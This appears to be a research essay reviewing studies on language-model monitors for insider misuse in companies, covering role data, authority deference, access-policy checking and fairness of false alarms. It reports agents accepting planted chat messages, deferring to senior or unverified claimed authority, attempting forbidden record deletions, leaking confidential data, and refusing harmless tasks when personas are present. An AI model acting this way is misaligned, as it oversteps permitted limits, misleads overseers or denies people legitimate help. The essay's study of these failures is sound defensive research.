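Flynt (2026) gave ten newer models a harder test in *OrgForge-IT*. A conventional program simulated 51 days at a company and decided every event, while a language model wrote only the text of messages. This kept the records from contradicting one another, as they might if a model invented everything. The simulation produced 2,904 records, 106 of which came from misuse by three employees. Jordan carelessly left a password in some code. Tasha, who was disgruntled, worked odd hours and looked at other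 departments' tickets. Jax stole data by collecting files over several days and then moving them out. Jax also tricked a colleague, Chris, by phone to get into his account.

Each model worked in three stages. It first read records from before the misuse began, when anyone it flagged was a false alarm. It then read seven days at a time and picked out people with at least two suspicious signals. Finally, it read the full timeline and messages of each of these people and gave a verdict. The main scoring covered Tasha and Jax, and all ten models caught both. It left out Jordan because the two-signal rule would always miss a single mistake.

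| Model | Innocent staff flagged before any misuse | Cleared Chris |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Devstral 2 | 1 of 48 | Yes |
| DeepSeek v3.2, Mistral Large, GLM-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-Coder | About 1 of 48 | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3 of 48 | No |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39 of 48 | No |

The last eight models would tie on final verdicts alone, although one of them suspected four-fifths of the innocent staff. Flynt calls that a review system rather than a detection system.

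Chris's case is the best example in these studies of history clearing somebody. Seventeen minutes after Jax's phone call, a session began on Chris's account from a Mac at a residential address, using a login code from an authenticator app. Chris normally used an iPhone or Android device and approved his logins with a push notification or text message. He also kept working normally from the company network that day. Opus 4.6 and Devstral 2 concluded that someone else was using the account. The other eight models connected the strange session to Jax's call but still labelled Chris suspicious or a likely threat.

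The models had the necessary facts. Sonnet 4.6 wrote that Chris's other logins that day came from his known device on the company network, but still called him suspicious. So giving a monitor a person's history doesn't guarantee that the monitor will use it well. Two out of ten is a poor result, but the test covered only one victim in one simulated company, and the models date from March 2026 or earlier.

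One behaviour in OrgForge-IT, Tasha's reading of other departments' tickets, is suspicious only because of where she works. None of the ten models correctly cited it as evidence against her, and two cited it wrongly. All ten caught her by other signs, such as her odd hours and resentful messages. The simulation triggers behaviours partly at random, so there may have been little snooping to find. Even so, the models' success with Tasha is no evidence that they can use departmental roles.

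More history can also make a monitor worse. *Paranoid Monitors* (Yang, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on lengthened records of agents carrying out bank transfers. Once the records passed 30,000 tokens, or just over 20,000 words, standard monitors scored harmless records as more suspicious than malicious ones. A few weeks of one engineer's agent sessions could easily be longer than that. A short summary, such as the engineer's usual number of exports and the outcome of each past flag, may therefore be more useful than the full transcripts.

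### A higher threshold for administrators

Kausar and colleagues' framework uses role more explicitly than OrgForge-IT. As well as comparing people with their peers, it sets the threshold for a confirmed alert according to role and trust:

threshold = 4.0 + role offset + 1.2 × (trust − 0.5).

The role offset is 0 for ordinary staff, 0.8 for analysts and 1.2 for administrators. Each person's trust level starts at 0.70 and can range from 0.10 to 0.95. It falls by 0.18 when an alert about them proves correct and rises by 0.05 when one proves false. At the starting trust level, a confirmed alert requires a score above 4.24 for an ordinary employee and above 5.44 for an administrator.

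With these numbers, role can outweigh any record. After four confirmed cases of misuse, an administrator's trust reaches its minimum and the threshold falls to 4.72. An ordinary employee with the greatest possible trust has a threshold of 4.54. The system would therefore require more evidence against an administrator it had caught four times than against the most trusted ordinary employee. Administrators perform more unusual actions, which is a reason to adjust for role. But the peer comparison and the role-trained anomaly detectors already do this, so the offset may adjust for the same behaviour twice. The offset also conflicts with the argument that people who can do more damage should have a lower threshold.

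Kausar and colleagues tested several versions in a simulated organization of 42 people, eight of them malicious. A version that analyzed email and inferred intentions, but didn't compare people with their peers, caught all eight and averaged 49.3 false confirmed alerts per run. The next version required several kinds of evidence, compared people with their peers, and disregarded routine and scheduled activity. False alerts fell to 0.2 per run, but detection fell to 84% of the malicious users. The average time to detect one rose from about 16 simulation steps to 53, a delay that matters a great deal if the theft takes one step.

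They also tried the approach on the CERT Insider Threat Dataset, the field's most widely used collection of office logs. A simpler system based on rules and thresholds caught every malicious user, with about 80 false alarms a day. The new system caught 81% with about six false alarms a day, and 58% of the people it flagged were malicious. A plain Isolation Forest caught 90% with about 15 a day, so the better choice depends on whether the organization would rather miss fewer malicious users or check fewer innocent people.

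### The same detector with and without role

Kausar and colleagues' new version introduced the peer comparison along with several other changes, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from role. When they removed only the email evidence in the CERT test, the score that combines precision and recall fell only slightly, from 0.675 to 0.671. Removing role in the same way would have helped show how much it contributed. PRODIGAL compared different baselines within one system, but it compared personal history with peer groups, and a monitor can use both. The ELICIT and OrgForge-IT results come from systems with a fixed set of inputs. Some newer detectors don't use role at all. The detector in Song and Zheng's *INSIGHT-LLM* (2025) uses the text people write, its emotional tone, the order of their actions and their connections to other users and files.

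A simple, direct test would have the same monitor read the same sessions three times, with the correct roles, with no roles, and with the roles shuffled among people. The tester would keep the false-positive rate the same each time and count the misuse caught. The shuffled run is needed because adding any job title to a prompt might make a language model stricter or more lenient. If the monitor caught no more misuse with correct roles than with shuffled ones, it wouldn't really be using the roles.

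Running this test on synthetic data would give a partly circular answer. In Kausar and colleagues' simulation, privileged users export more files than other people by design, so knowing roles is bound to help a detector. Real jobs overlap more and change without anybody updating the directory. The simulation also makes nearly a fifth of staff malicious, which inflates precision.

The CERT dataset doesn't solve this. Kausar and colleagues describe it as real enterprise data, but Flynt points out that it is synthetic too. It also lacks the login-service records and the trickery between colleagues that OrgForge-IT includes. Scores on CERT can overstate how well a detector works. Flynt cites work in which existing detectors averaged 0.99 out of 1 on CERT and 0.83 on ChimeraLog, a newer simulated dataset. OrgForge-IT also has clues that a real investigator might not get, such as fields that mark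 a login as coming from a new device or an unusual address.

An organization can avoid some of these problems by using its own traffic. Almost all of it is harmless, so comparing the number of flags with and without role data would show fairly accurately how many false alarms the role data removes. The organization would have to stage misuse, as the ELICIT and PRODIGAL teams did, to measure how much more the monitor catches or misses when it knows the role. The people acting out the misuse should include data engineers and administrators. In the engineer example, if only other employees took part, the exemption would remove about 10,000 false alarms and appear to cause no missed misuse, because the test would include no misuse by engineers.

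## Do language models reason well about roles?

A monitor with accurate role data can still misjudge a request if its language model is wrong about what a role permits. In Flynt's simulated company, for example, none of the ten models correctly used Tasha's department as evidence against her. Most other research on models and roles has tested agents rather than monitors. An agent that sends a salary file to the wrong person might still spot the same mistake in another agent's log, so results on agents are only indirect evidence about monitors. A few of the studies below include something closer to a monitor, such as a model that checks another model's database queries.

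### Sharing information up, down and across a company

*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models as office agents. In each case, an employee asks the agent to write to someone, and the agent searches the employee's email, chats and documents for material. It finds four essential items, which the message needs, and four sensitive ones, which are on the same topic but shouldn't be shared with the recipient. For example, if a manager wants to send an engineer feedback on code, the engineer's failed tests are essential, while the manager's thoughts about delaying the engineer's promotion are sensitive.

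The 125 cases divide evenly among five directions of information flow, based on the recipient's position relative to the sender. The violation rate is the share of cases in which the agent reveals at least one sensitive item. The leakage rate is the share of sensitive items it reveals, and the conveyance rate is the share of essential items it includes. The averages across the nine models are as follows.

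| Direction | Violation rate | Leakage rate | Conveyance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upward, to a superior | 40% | 20% | 88% |
| Lateral, to a peer | 36% | 16% | 85% |
| Diagonal, across the organization | 30% | 15% | 82% |
| External, to an outsider | 23% | 8% | 89% |
| Downward, to a subordinate | 21% | 10% | 87% |

Overall violation rates ranged from 15.8% for DeepSeek-R1 to 50.9% for Grok-3. DeepSeek-R1's rate was low partly because it conveyed only 53% of the essential items. Across models and directions, conveying more of the essential items was loosely associated with more violations, with a correlation of 0.39. However, when writing to outsiders, GPT-4.1 included over 99% of the essential items and had a violation rate of 8%.

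GPT-5 committed more violations and left out more essential items under pressure from the user. Its violation rate was 28% with neutral instructions, rose substantially when the user asked for a thorough and concrete message, and nearly doubled when the user listed specific material to draw on. Part of that last increase reflects obedience more than poor judgment, because in the published example the manager directly tells the agent to mention the delayed promotion. A monitor reading that session would have to decide whether the manager has the authority to reveal the delay.

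Among three sizes of GPT-4.1, the larger models conveyed more information but also leaked more. Extra reasoning reduced GPT-5's violations only slightly, and instructions also helped only a little. Telling GPT-5 to consider the sender's and recipient's roles before writing cut its violation rate from 28% to 22%. A general instruction to withhold sensitive information protected information about as well, cutting the rate to 21%, but preserved fewer of the essential items (81% against 85%).

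The judgments behind these figures are fairly reliable. Three office workers agreed with 82.5% to 95% of the labels for essential and sensitive items. When the judging model disagreed with the human majority about whether something had been disclosed, it had usually missed a disclosure, so the true disclosure rates may be somewhat higher. But the tested models, which include GPT-4o and Grok-3, are well behind current models.

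### Does deference explain the upward result?

All nine models committed violations more often when writing to superiors than to subordinates. They did so nearly as often with peers as with superiors, although peers have no higher rank to defer to. The pattern in the table therefore looks at least as much like caution toward subordinates and outsiders as like deference to rank.

The models may also have assumed that superiors are entitled to know more, which is often true. A manager can usually see a team's budget and staff problems, while the team can't see the manager's. But a model that relied on this assumption would leak information to superiors who had no right to it, such as an employee's medical news. Fu and colleagues found that, with Grok-3, personal data often leaked to superiors and peers.

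Differences between the cases could produce the same gap. Each direction has its own tasks and sensitive items, and a plan to dismiss someone is easier to recognize as confidential than a colleague's casual complaint. If the downward cases contained more obvious secrets, they would be easier regardless of how the models handled rank. To separate these explanations, a test would have to keep the task and items the same and change only the recipient's rank.

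Even a clear finding of deference here wouldn't show how models treat a senior requester, because in the upward cases a subordinate gives the instructions and the superior only receives the message. The violation rate was lowest in the downward cases, where managers give the instructions.

### The same claim from an intern and a vice president

Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, had ten models act as agents reviewing a technical incident and recording its cause. Someone told the reviewer that an outside vendor was responsible, although the records showed an internal cause. The claim stayed the same, but the person making it changed. The reviewers officially blamed the vendor in 1.7% of 120 runs when the claim came from an intern, and in 20% of 120 runs when it came from a vice president with power over the reviewer. They also opened fewer of the records that would have corrected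 the mistake when the vice president made the claim.

Of these tests, this one is closest to a monitor's job, because the reviewer has to check a person's claim against evidence. Four of the ten models never blamed the vendor on the vice president's word, while Grok 4.20 did so in 8 of 12 runs.

A smaller follow-up tested the effects of title and power separately. Reviewers got the cause wrong in 13 of 24 runs when the person had power over them and in 7 of 24 when the person didn't. Errors were slightly less common when the person's title was vice president than when it was engineer. With so few runs, the effect of power could be due to chance (p = 0.07). If the effect is real, removing job titles from a monitor's input would do little good as long as the input still indicated that the requester could overrule the monitor or punish its operators.

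*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a test in which five agents handled a clinical case in sequence and the third made a biased recommendation. Telling the last two agents that the third was "highly experienced" raised the error rate of the whole process from 0% to 100%, even though the prompt also warned that authorities can be mistaken.

Other experiments found smaller effects. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) had six models play both sides of conversations between people of different status, such as a principal and a teacher. The models complied with unsafe requests 2.0 to 3.7 percentage points more often when the requester had the higher status. For GPT-5, compliance rose from 5.2% to 7.4%. But a model playing a teacher may just be portraying how a teacher would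 treat a principal. This result is a reason to write a monitor's instructions without giving it a place in the hierarchy.

### Claimed authority and company policy

The vice president in the incident test had a real position in the simulated company. Other requesters may only claim authority, or cite approval that nobody recorded. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) describes a coding task in which a supposed policy owner cites a rule whose source isn't available. Two Claude models, working as agents with the same tools, found the same gap in the evidence. The Sonnet model noted that the rule still needed verification and didn't change the code. The Opus model, from a more capable tier, accepted the supposed policy owner's word as authorization and made the change.

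In October 2026, Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues tested 19 models, including recent ones such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, as agents in simulated companies (*An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon*, 2026). Each model attempted 41 tasks three times. The agents could try to change anything in ten business systems, but a gateway blocked and recorded every attempt. Code flagged possible violations, and a person read each flagged run. Of the 2,304 runs that produced an answer, 40% contained a violation, and the rate for individual models ranged from 22% to 55%.

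In a few tasks, an employee pushes the agent to break company policy. One urges it to grant administrator access that nobody has approved, and another wants confidential deal details posted where a partner company can read them. In a third, a calm, senior-sounding user, played by a language model, spends several turns asking the agent to delete records that the company must keep. The agents mostly did not comply. Across the whole benchmark, five models took forbidden actions in a total of only 13 runs, and nearly all of these actions were attempts at the deletion. At most 23% of the deletion task's 57 runs involved an attempt. Nobody ran that task with a junior-sounding user, so we can't tell whether seniority made a difference.

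The same agents did much worse at judging which source has authority on a question. In one task, the support system listed a customer's ticket as solved, while planted chat messages said someone had reopened it. Sixteen of the 19 models accepted the messages, in 47 of 57 runs. Twelve models also gave a customer a confidential score that only the account team should see, and seven of them did so every time. An agent that refuses an improper order may therefore still accept a false statement that the order is proper. A monitor with the same weakness could clear the analyst's export because a chat message says the table owner approved it.

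Good judgment in one department also didn't carry over to another. GPT-6 Astra had no violations in 18 runs on refunds and orders but 12 in 36 runs on confidential fields and planted documents. Claude Opus 5.5 had 12 violations in the 18 runs on refunds and orders but only 3 in the other 36. A company that tests its monitor only on customer-support roles would learn little about how it handles finance roles.

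### Applying a written access policy

When a company has written down what each role may see, the model only has to apply the rule. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) tested this with questions about databases from two public collections, Spider and the more complex BIRD. The study gave each database four roles, ranging from one with full access to one that could see only a few harmless tables. The model received a question, the user's role and the access policy. It was supposed to write the database query if the role had access to every table and column the query needed, and refuse otherwise.

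They compared three designs. In the first, a single model decides and writes the query in one step. In the second, one model writes the query without considering access, and a second model, the verifier, checks it against the policy. The third is a single model fine-tuned (trained further) on examples of correct approvals and refusals. The one-step and fine-tuned models work as agents. The verifier is much like a monitor, because it reads another model's proposed action and decides whether to block it.

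The results below are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and reach 1 only when a system produces no false positives or false negatives. The prompts for the first two designs contained no worked examples.

| Model | Spider: one step | Spider: verifier | Spider: fine-tuned | BIRD: one step | BIRD: verifier | BIRD: fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.80 | 0.88 | – | 0.70 | 0.85 | – |
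| DeepSeek-R1 (14B version) | 0.83 | 0.88 | – | 0.76 | 0.85 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.66 |

Separate verification helped every model, and the weakest gained the most. But when the prompts included worked examples, GPT-4o-mini scored lower with a verifier than without one on both collections, Spider and BIRD. Fine-tuning gave the best score on Spider, which supplied the training examples, but much of the benefit disappeared on BIRD. A company that fine-tuned a monitor on one set of systems might see a similar drop when it added another.

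Scores depended more on the verifier than on the model that wrote the queries. With Llama or Mistral as the verifier, scores on Spider fell to between 0.66 and 0.69, whichever model wrote the query. Removing the request for step-by-step reasoning lowered the best verifier score on Spider from 0.88 to 0.80.

All three designs did worse with long policies. On BIRD, the verifier design's F1 score fell from 0.90 with short policies (about 2,700 characters on average) to 0.69 with long ones (about 22,700). The reported rate of false permits, in which the system allows a forbidden query, changed as follows.

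| Design | Short policy | Medium policy | Long policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step (GPT-4o-mini) | 12.8% | 22.8% | 19.2% |
| Verifier (GPT-4o-mini) | 5.5% | 17.3% | 33.0% |
| Fine-tuned (Mistral) | 8.0% | 20.0% | 40.0% |

The verifier's reported rates for long policies conflict. Its recall, supposedly the share of forbidden queries it refused, is 97%, yet it is also reported to have permitted 33% of them. The numbers agree if recall instead describes the queries that should be permitted and the 33% is a share of all queries, but then the verifier permitted more than half of the forbidden ones. On either reading, its overall score dropped sharply as the policy grew. Because of this uncertainty, the study is better evidence on overall accuracy than on how each design trades false permits against wrong refusals.

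Klisura and colleagues also tested GPT-4o-mini on requests in an invented organization, where the right answer could be full access, partial access or rejection. Verification raised the average F1 score from 0.29 to 0.38 on easy cases and from 0.20 to 0.25 on hard ones, but both results are still poor. All of these models are small or old, and current ones would probably do better.

Language models may not be needed to check whether a role permits a request. Klisura and colleagues got the correct answers for the database questions from a simple program that compared each query's tables and columns with the role's permissions.

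### Knowing the recipient, and knowing the task

*Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) introduced AgentCIBench, which tests agents that handle a person's messages, calendar, notes and shopping. Each of its 117 scenarios contains information the agent must share and information it must withhold. The 15 agents tested leaked something in 68% of scenarios on average. The researchers searched for scenarios that made other agents leak, so this rate is a poor guide to how often agents leak in ordinary use, but the differences between agents are informative.

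In 24 scenarios, the main difficulty was that content suitable for one recipient was unsuitable for another, as with family and colleagues. Of the runs in which the agent attempted the task, Claude Opus 4.7 leaked unsuitable content in 12.5%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 46% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 100%. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also the best at including the required information, so general competence didn't ensure good judgment about recipients.

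Averaged over three models, requiring the agent to name the recipient and the norms for that recipient before writing reduced leakage in attempted tasks from 52% to 16% and raised the share of tasks with all the required information from 63% to 86%. But an instruction to use only what the task directly required, with no mention of the recipient's role, reduced leakage to 19%. Most of the gain may therefore come from making the agent select information deliberately.

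Goel and Gurevych also tested a separate model that removed unsuitable material from each message before the agent sent it. This filter resembles a monitor and lacked the context of the task. It cut leakage across all runs from 38% to 10%, but it also deleted things the recipient needed, so the share of tasks with all the required information dropped from 63% to 23%. A monitor given the recipient's role but not the request or the ticket could make the same mistake.

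### Identities that should make no difference

Access to a table may properly depend on someone's duties, but not on their age, race or religion. Researchers knew by 2024 that such details could affect a model's safeguards. Li, Chen and Saphra found that GPT-3.5 refused some requests more often when the user's biography described them as younger, female or Asian-American. Asma Ghandeharioun and colleagues found that a model's representation of its user strongly affected what harmful content it would produce.

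In *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested ten later models as assistants, using 5,747 requests for help with unlawful acts that they built from Chinese and US court cases. The models gave unlawful help more often to people who stated lower-prestige occupations, to older people in the Chinese cases, and to people from non-White groups in the US cases. Groups that DeepSeek-R1 portrayed as less warm or less competent in its written reasoning tended to receive more of this help.

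Vijjini and colleagues found the opposite effect, with higher-status requesters getting more unsafe help. Their set-up was different, though, because they also gave the responding model a position to play. Together, the two results make it hard to predict whom a particular monitor would favor. It might be lenient with a director because of the title, or with a cleaner because it doesn't associate cleaners with fraud.

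Mentioning an identity in the prompt can also make models refuse needlessly. In *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), models wrongly refused 14.7% of harmless tasks on average when the prompt included a social or demographic persona, far more than without one. When the persona was Black, some models never refused and others refused up to 40% of the time. A monitor with a similar bias would flag some employees more than others for the same work, even if its overall false-positive rate looked acceptable.

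### How role should reach the monitor

A company could describe the requester's role in the monitor's prompt as free text, such as "the requester is a senior vice president who runs the migration". The incident test and the planted chat messages are both reasons to avoid this. Free text mixes duties with rank, and the monitor may not be able to tell a verified fact from something the requester wrote. If the analyst claims to be on the data engineering team, the monitor can extract the claim and have a program check it against the staff directory. The claim should not lower the suspicion score until the program confirms it.

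Structured fields are safer if the login, directory and ticket systems fill them in and the requester can't edit them. Ma and colleagues tested something similar on agents. In 70 of 90 runs, a specialist agent's restricted information, such as a performance rating, reached someone with no right to it. The specialist could have asked what the requester was allowed to see, but never did. After a fix that sent the requester's verified permissions with the request, no restricted information got out in 20 runs, and the agents still answered every request. The test used only one model, and 20 runs without a leak are still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 14%.

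For the customer-records export, useful fields would show whether the requester may export this table, which ticket applies, where the data may go and who approved the export. The model should not be given the requester's name, age, salary grade or power over the security team. If the company wants to examine executives more closely, its software can apply a lower review threshold to their sessions after the model has scored them, without giving the model the requester's rank.

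A separate check should handle anything a fixed rule can decide. For example, a program can compare the upload address with the ticket and give the monitor a result such as "destination does not match" instead of 20,000 characters of policy. Klisura and colleagues' results support separating the access decision from the work, but they tested a second language model for making that decision, not a program. The main reason to use a program is that it applies the rule consistently.

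The company still has to test its own monitor, since nearly all of this evidence comes from agents, not monitors. It can copy real and staged sessions, change only the requester's rank, name or stated background, and compare the flags. If changing one of these details altered the decision in 5% of sessions, a test with 60 pairs would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one such case. Running each version several times would show how much of the difference is random. The test should also include pairs in which only the requester's permission changes, because a monitor that ignored everything about the requester would pass all the other pairs.

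## Who bears the false alarms?

A monitor can pass all these paired tests and still give one group most of its false alarms, because people in different jobs do different things. In the data engineer example, flagging every bulk export raises false alarms on 20% of the engineers' harmless sessions and 0.1% of everyone else's. At 20 harmless sessions a month, an engineer gets about four false alarms a month, while a colleague in another department gets about one every four years.

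Exempting engineers shifts the burden to the customers whose records a thief among them could take. The ticket check falls between the two.

| | Harmless sessions flagged | Misuse caught | Flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers, every export flagged | 20% | 80% | 0.16% |
| Engineers, exempt | 0% | 0% | No flags |
| Engineers, flagged only without a matching ticket | 1% | 60% | 2.3% |
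| Everyone else, under all three rules | 0.1% | 80% | 6.3% |

### Three kinds of equality

Each column gives a way to define equal treatment. Equal false-positive rates mean that a harmless session is equally likely to be flagged in every group. Equal recall means that the monitor catches the same share of each group's misuse, and equal precision means that a flag is equally likely to be right in every group. Flagging every export achieves only equal recall.

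Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the three usually can't hold together. With b for the base rate, r for recall, q for precision and f for the false-positive rate, her formula is

f = b / (1 − b) × (1 − q) / q × r.

This is the earlier formula for precision, solved for f. If two groups have the same precision and recall, the last two terms are the same for both, so the false-positive rate is proportional to the odds of misuse, b / (1 − b). Those odds are 1 to 2,499 for engineers and 1 to 11,874 for everyone else, so the engineers' false-positive rate would have to be 4.75 times as high. When base rates differ, precision, recall and the false-positive rate can all match only if the monitor raises no false alarms.

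But the arithmetic explains very little of the engineers' false alarms. A monitor with the same recall and precision for engineers as for everyone else would flag about 0.48% of harmless engineer sessions instead of 20%. Most of the gap exists because a bulk export is weak evidence against an engineer, and a company can fix that by using better evidence.

Chouldechova was studying COMPAS, a score that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. The news organization ProPublica had found that Black defendants who didn't reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high risk. The developer replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups. Both claims were true of the data, which covered 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida. The recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so even with equal precision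 and recall, the false-positive rate would have been about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants.

*Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues that unequal false-positive rates are not unfair in themselves. On this view, a person has grounds to complain if the same score means different things for different groups, or if the groups face different thresholds without good reason. Engineers can still complain about the export rule, since a flag on an engineer is about 40 times less likely to be right. But everyone else can complain about the exemption, because the monitor then ignores engineers' exports even when a review would be worthwhile.

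False-positive rates can also improve without helping anybody. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) points out that the rate falls if harmless cases increase while the number of false alarms stays the same. If engineers doubled their harmless sessions by using the agent for trivial status checks, their rate would drop from 20% to 10%, but they would still get 10,000 false flags a month. A company should therefore count false flags per person as well as per session.

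The right measure depends on what a flag does. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that equal false-negative rates (equivalently, equal recall) may matter most when a screening test only prompts a second look. Equal false-positive rates matter more when the result is detention. The consequences of an office monitor's flags also vary, as one might take a reviewer five minutes and another might suspend someone's account. I would put most weight on false alarms wherever a flag interrupts work or goes on a person's record.

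Forcing the false-positive rates to match can make things worse. In that book's simulation, lowering the threshold for the group with the lower base rate raises its false-positive rate to 26.9%, the same as the other group's. This catches more true cases in the first group, but people in the other group face as many false alarms as before.

All these calculations also need a base rate of misuse for each group, which a company estimates mainly from the misuse it has already found. Martin and Mercer (2025) warn in *I'm Sorry Dave* that organizations tend to underestimate insider activity because capable insiders hide it. If a company has spent years checking engineers and hardly looked at marketing, its records will show more misuse by engineers even if they misuse the system no more than marketing does.

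### When a role stands in for a protected trait

A person's job isn't a protected characteristic, but it is often linked to ones that are, such as sex, nationality or age. Suppose a support team and a sales team each run the same number of harmless sessions. Women make up 70% of support and 30% of sales, and everyone uses the agent equally often. If the monitor flags 2% of harmless sessions in support and 0.5% in sales, it wrongly flags 1.55% of women's harmless sessions and 0.95% of men's, even though it has no data on anyone's sex.

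Whether this is unfair depends on why support gets more flags. If support staff handle more sensitive records, some difference may be justified, though checking for an open customer case might remove most of it. If the monitor treats junior staff as less trustworthy, the difference has no such justification. Comparing women and men within the support team would miss the problem, because their flag rates could be identical.

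Behaviour can also be closely connected with a trait such as nationality or disability. An employee with family abroad is more likely to log in from another country. A blind employee who uses a screen reader may move through files in an unusual pattern, and the activity of someone returning from medical leave will differ sharply from their recent baseline. A monitor that uses history could flag all three.

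Traditional vetting has the same weakness. According to Martin and Mercer, employers may judge applicants less trustworthy because of suspicious travel, large debts or associations with hostile groups, and strict vetting may also include psychological assessments. They say that many established practices have little empirical support, and that practitioners still struggle to find reliable predictors of insider risk. Some personality traits, such as narcissism, are associated with only a slightly higher risk. A company that gives its monitor this kind of information therefore risks discrimination in return for evidence of doubtful value.

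### How one flag leads to another

Past flags are less objective than they seem, because they depend on where somebody looked. Researchers first studied this in policing. Kristian Lum and William Isaac used drug-crime records from Oakland, California, to test PredPol, a program for predicting crime hotspots, and found that it would send officers to predominantly Black neighbourhoods. *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) explains that new arrests there become training data, which sends still more officers to the same places.

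*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and Neville, 2017) models the process mathematically and proves that police can keep returning to the same areas regardless of the true crime rate. The same could happen in an office where two teams have equal rates of misuse and reviewers find, on average, one case for every 25 hours they spend on either team. By luck, they find three cases in team A and one in team B, so the company gives A 75 of the next 100 hours and B 25. Reviewers can now expect to find three cases in A and one in B again, which seems to confirm that A is the problem.

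Dividing the cases by the hours fixes the error, since both teams then show four cases per 100 hours. Ensign and colleagues show that correcting the inputs to a predictive system can also stop the loop and let the system learn the true rates. They found that crime reports from the public weaken the loop but can't remove it without such a correction. Tips from coworkers would probably help an office monitor in the same limited way, and coworkers have their own prejudices.

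The loop can also affect individuals. Suppose a monitor normally flags 1% of harmless sessions, but uses a lower threshold for anyone it flagged the month before and so flags 5% of their harmless sessions. An honest employee with 20 sessions a month would have an 18% chance of being flagged at the normal threshold and a 64% chance at the lower one. In the long run, about a third of such employees would be under the lower threshold at any time.

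Counting only the flags that a reviewer upheld nearly solves this. If reviewers wrongly uphold 2% of false flags, fewer than one in 200 honest employees would be subject to the lower threshold. This would help much more than most changes to the monitor could, and the company would only need to record how each review ended.

### The China Initiative

Under the US Justice Department's China Initiative, suspicion came to depend on people's background. The department started the initiative in November 2018 to counter economic espionage and trade-secret theft for China's benefit. Its stated rationale was that about 80% of its economic-espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state, and about 60% of its trade-secret cases had some connection to China.

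These figures show the share of known espionage cases that involve China, not the share of people with ties to China who commit espionage. If ten people in a workforce of a million were spies, and eight of them belonged to a group of 50,000 with such ties, 49,992 members of that group would still be innocent. The case figures also can't show how many spies for other countries went unnoticed while investigators concentrated on China.

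In December 2021, MIT Technology Review published an analysis of 77 cases it had linked to the initiative. Nearly 90% of the 148 people charged were of Chinese heritage, and about a quarter had been convicted by then. Many cases against academics involved undisclosed ties to Chinese institutions but no charge of spying. One defendant, Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee, lost his job and spent more than a year under house arrest over charges that he had hidden such ties from NASA. A judge acquitted him in September 2021.

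The department ended the initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, the official who reviewed it, said he found no sign that prejudice drove the department's decisions. But he concluded that grouping the cases by country had helped create a harmful perception that the department treated people with ties to China differently. This perception arose even though the initiative had an honest purpose and prosecutors reviewed cases individually.

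*Caught in the Crossfire* (2022) reports a survey of 1,304 researchers of Chinese origin at US universities. Those who felt afraid or unwelcome because of the initiative were more inclined to leave the country, even after controlling for insults they had suffered elsewhere. Among those who meant to keep applying for federal grants, 95% relied on grants for their research, so continuing to apply doesn't mean they felt safe. The paper notes that its convenience sample, and respondents' wish to give approved answers, may exaggerate the harm. Prosecution is far more frightening than a query from the security team. But an employee who needs the company's agent to do their job is in a similar position to those grant applicants, so steady use of the agent would be weak evidence that staff don't mind the monitor.

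### What a false alarm costs

The earlier calculation for engineers' exports counted only the $10 cost of a review. About one export in 626 was a theft, with an assumed loss of $50,000, so a flag is worth raising only if its full cost is below about $80. If an engineer whose time costs $60 an hour can do nothing else during the review, flags cost more than they save once the average delay exceeds 70 minutes. The security budget includes reviewers' time but not engineers' delays, which may cost more.

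Investigations harm innocent people more. If reviewers opened one for every 1,000 false flags, about ten innocent engineers would be investigated each month. The same rule catches 16 thefts by engineers in a month. The Trenchant developer's experience suggests that colleagues may hear that security has copied someone's laptop but never hear that the case was closed.

Monitoring also affects people who never receive a flag. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance, and counterproductive work behavior* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined the results of many earlier studies. Monitored employees were slightly less satisfied and slightly more stressed, with both correlations at about 0.1. They performed no better, and harmful behaviour at work, such as breaking rules, was slightly more common among them. Most of the studies covered older technology,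 such as cameras and activity tracking. The results are a reason not to assume that monitoring will improve conduct, but they don't show how many thefts an AI monitor would deter.

Staff who dislike the monitor may take their work to a personal chatbot, where the company can't see it. The engineers with four false flags a month have the strongest reason to do so, and their work involves the most sensitive data.

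Employees who report wrongdoing are a harder case. An employee who suspects that the company is hiding a safety defect might ask the agent to find old test reports and save copies. A monitor could mistake this for an employee collecting documents before leaving for a competitor. If the flag goes to a manager named in those reports, it exposes the whistleblower to the person they are reporting. Martin and Mercer list confidential reporting channels among the ordinary protections against insiders, so a company that frightens off such reports also loses a way to catch misuse. The company should keep the monitor out of those channels and send flags involving possible complaints to someone independent of the managers concerned.

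### What employers must do by law

The EU's AI Act classifies systems that monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) say that behaviour includes a worker's actual or potential compliance with workplace rules, and give "employee risk profiling" as an example. The guidelines exclude systems that an employer uses only to protect property and company assets.

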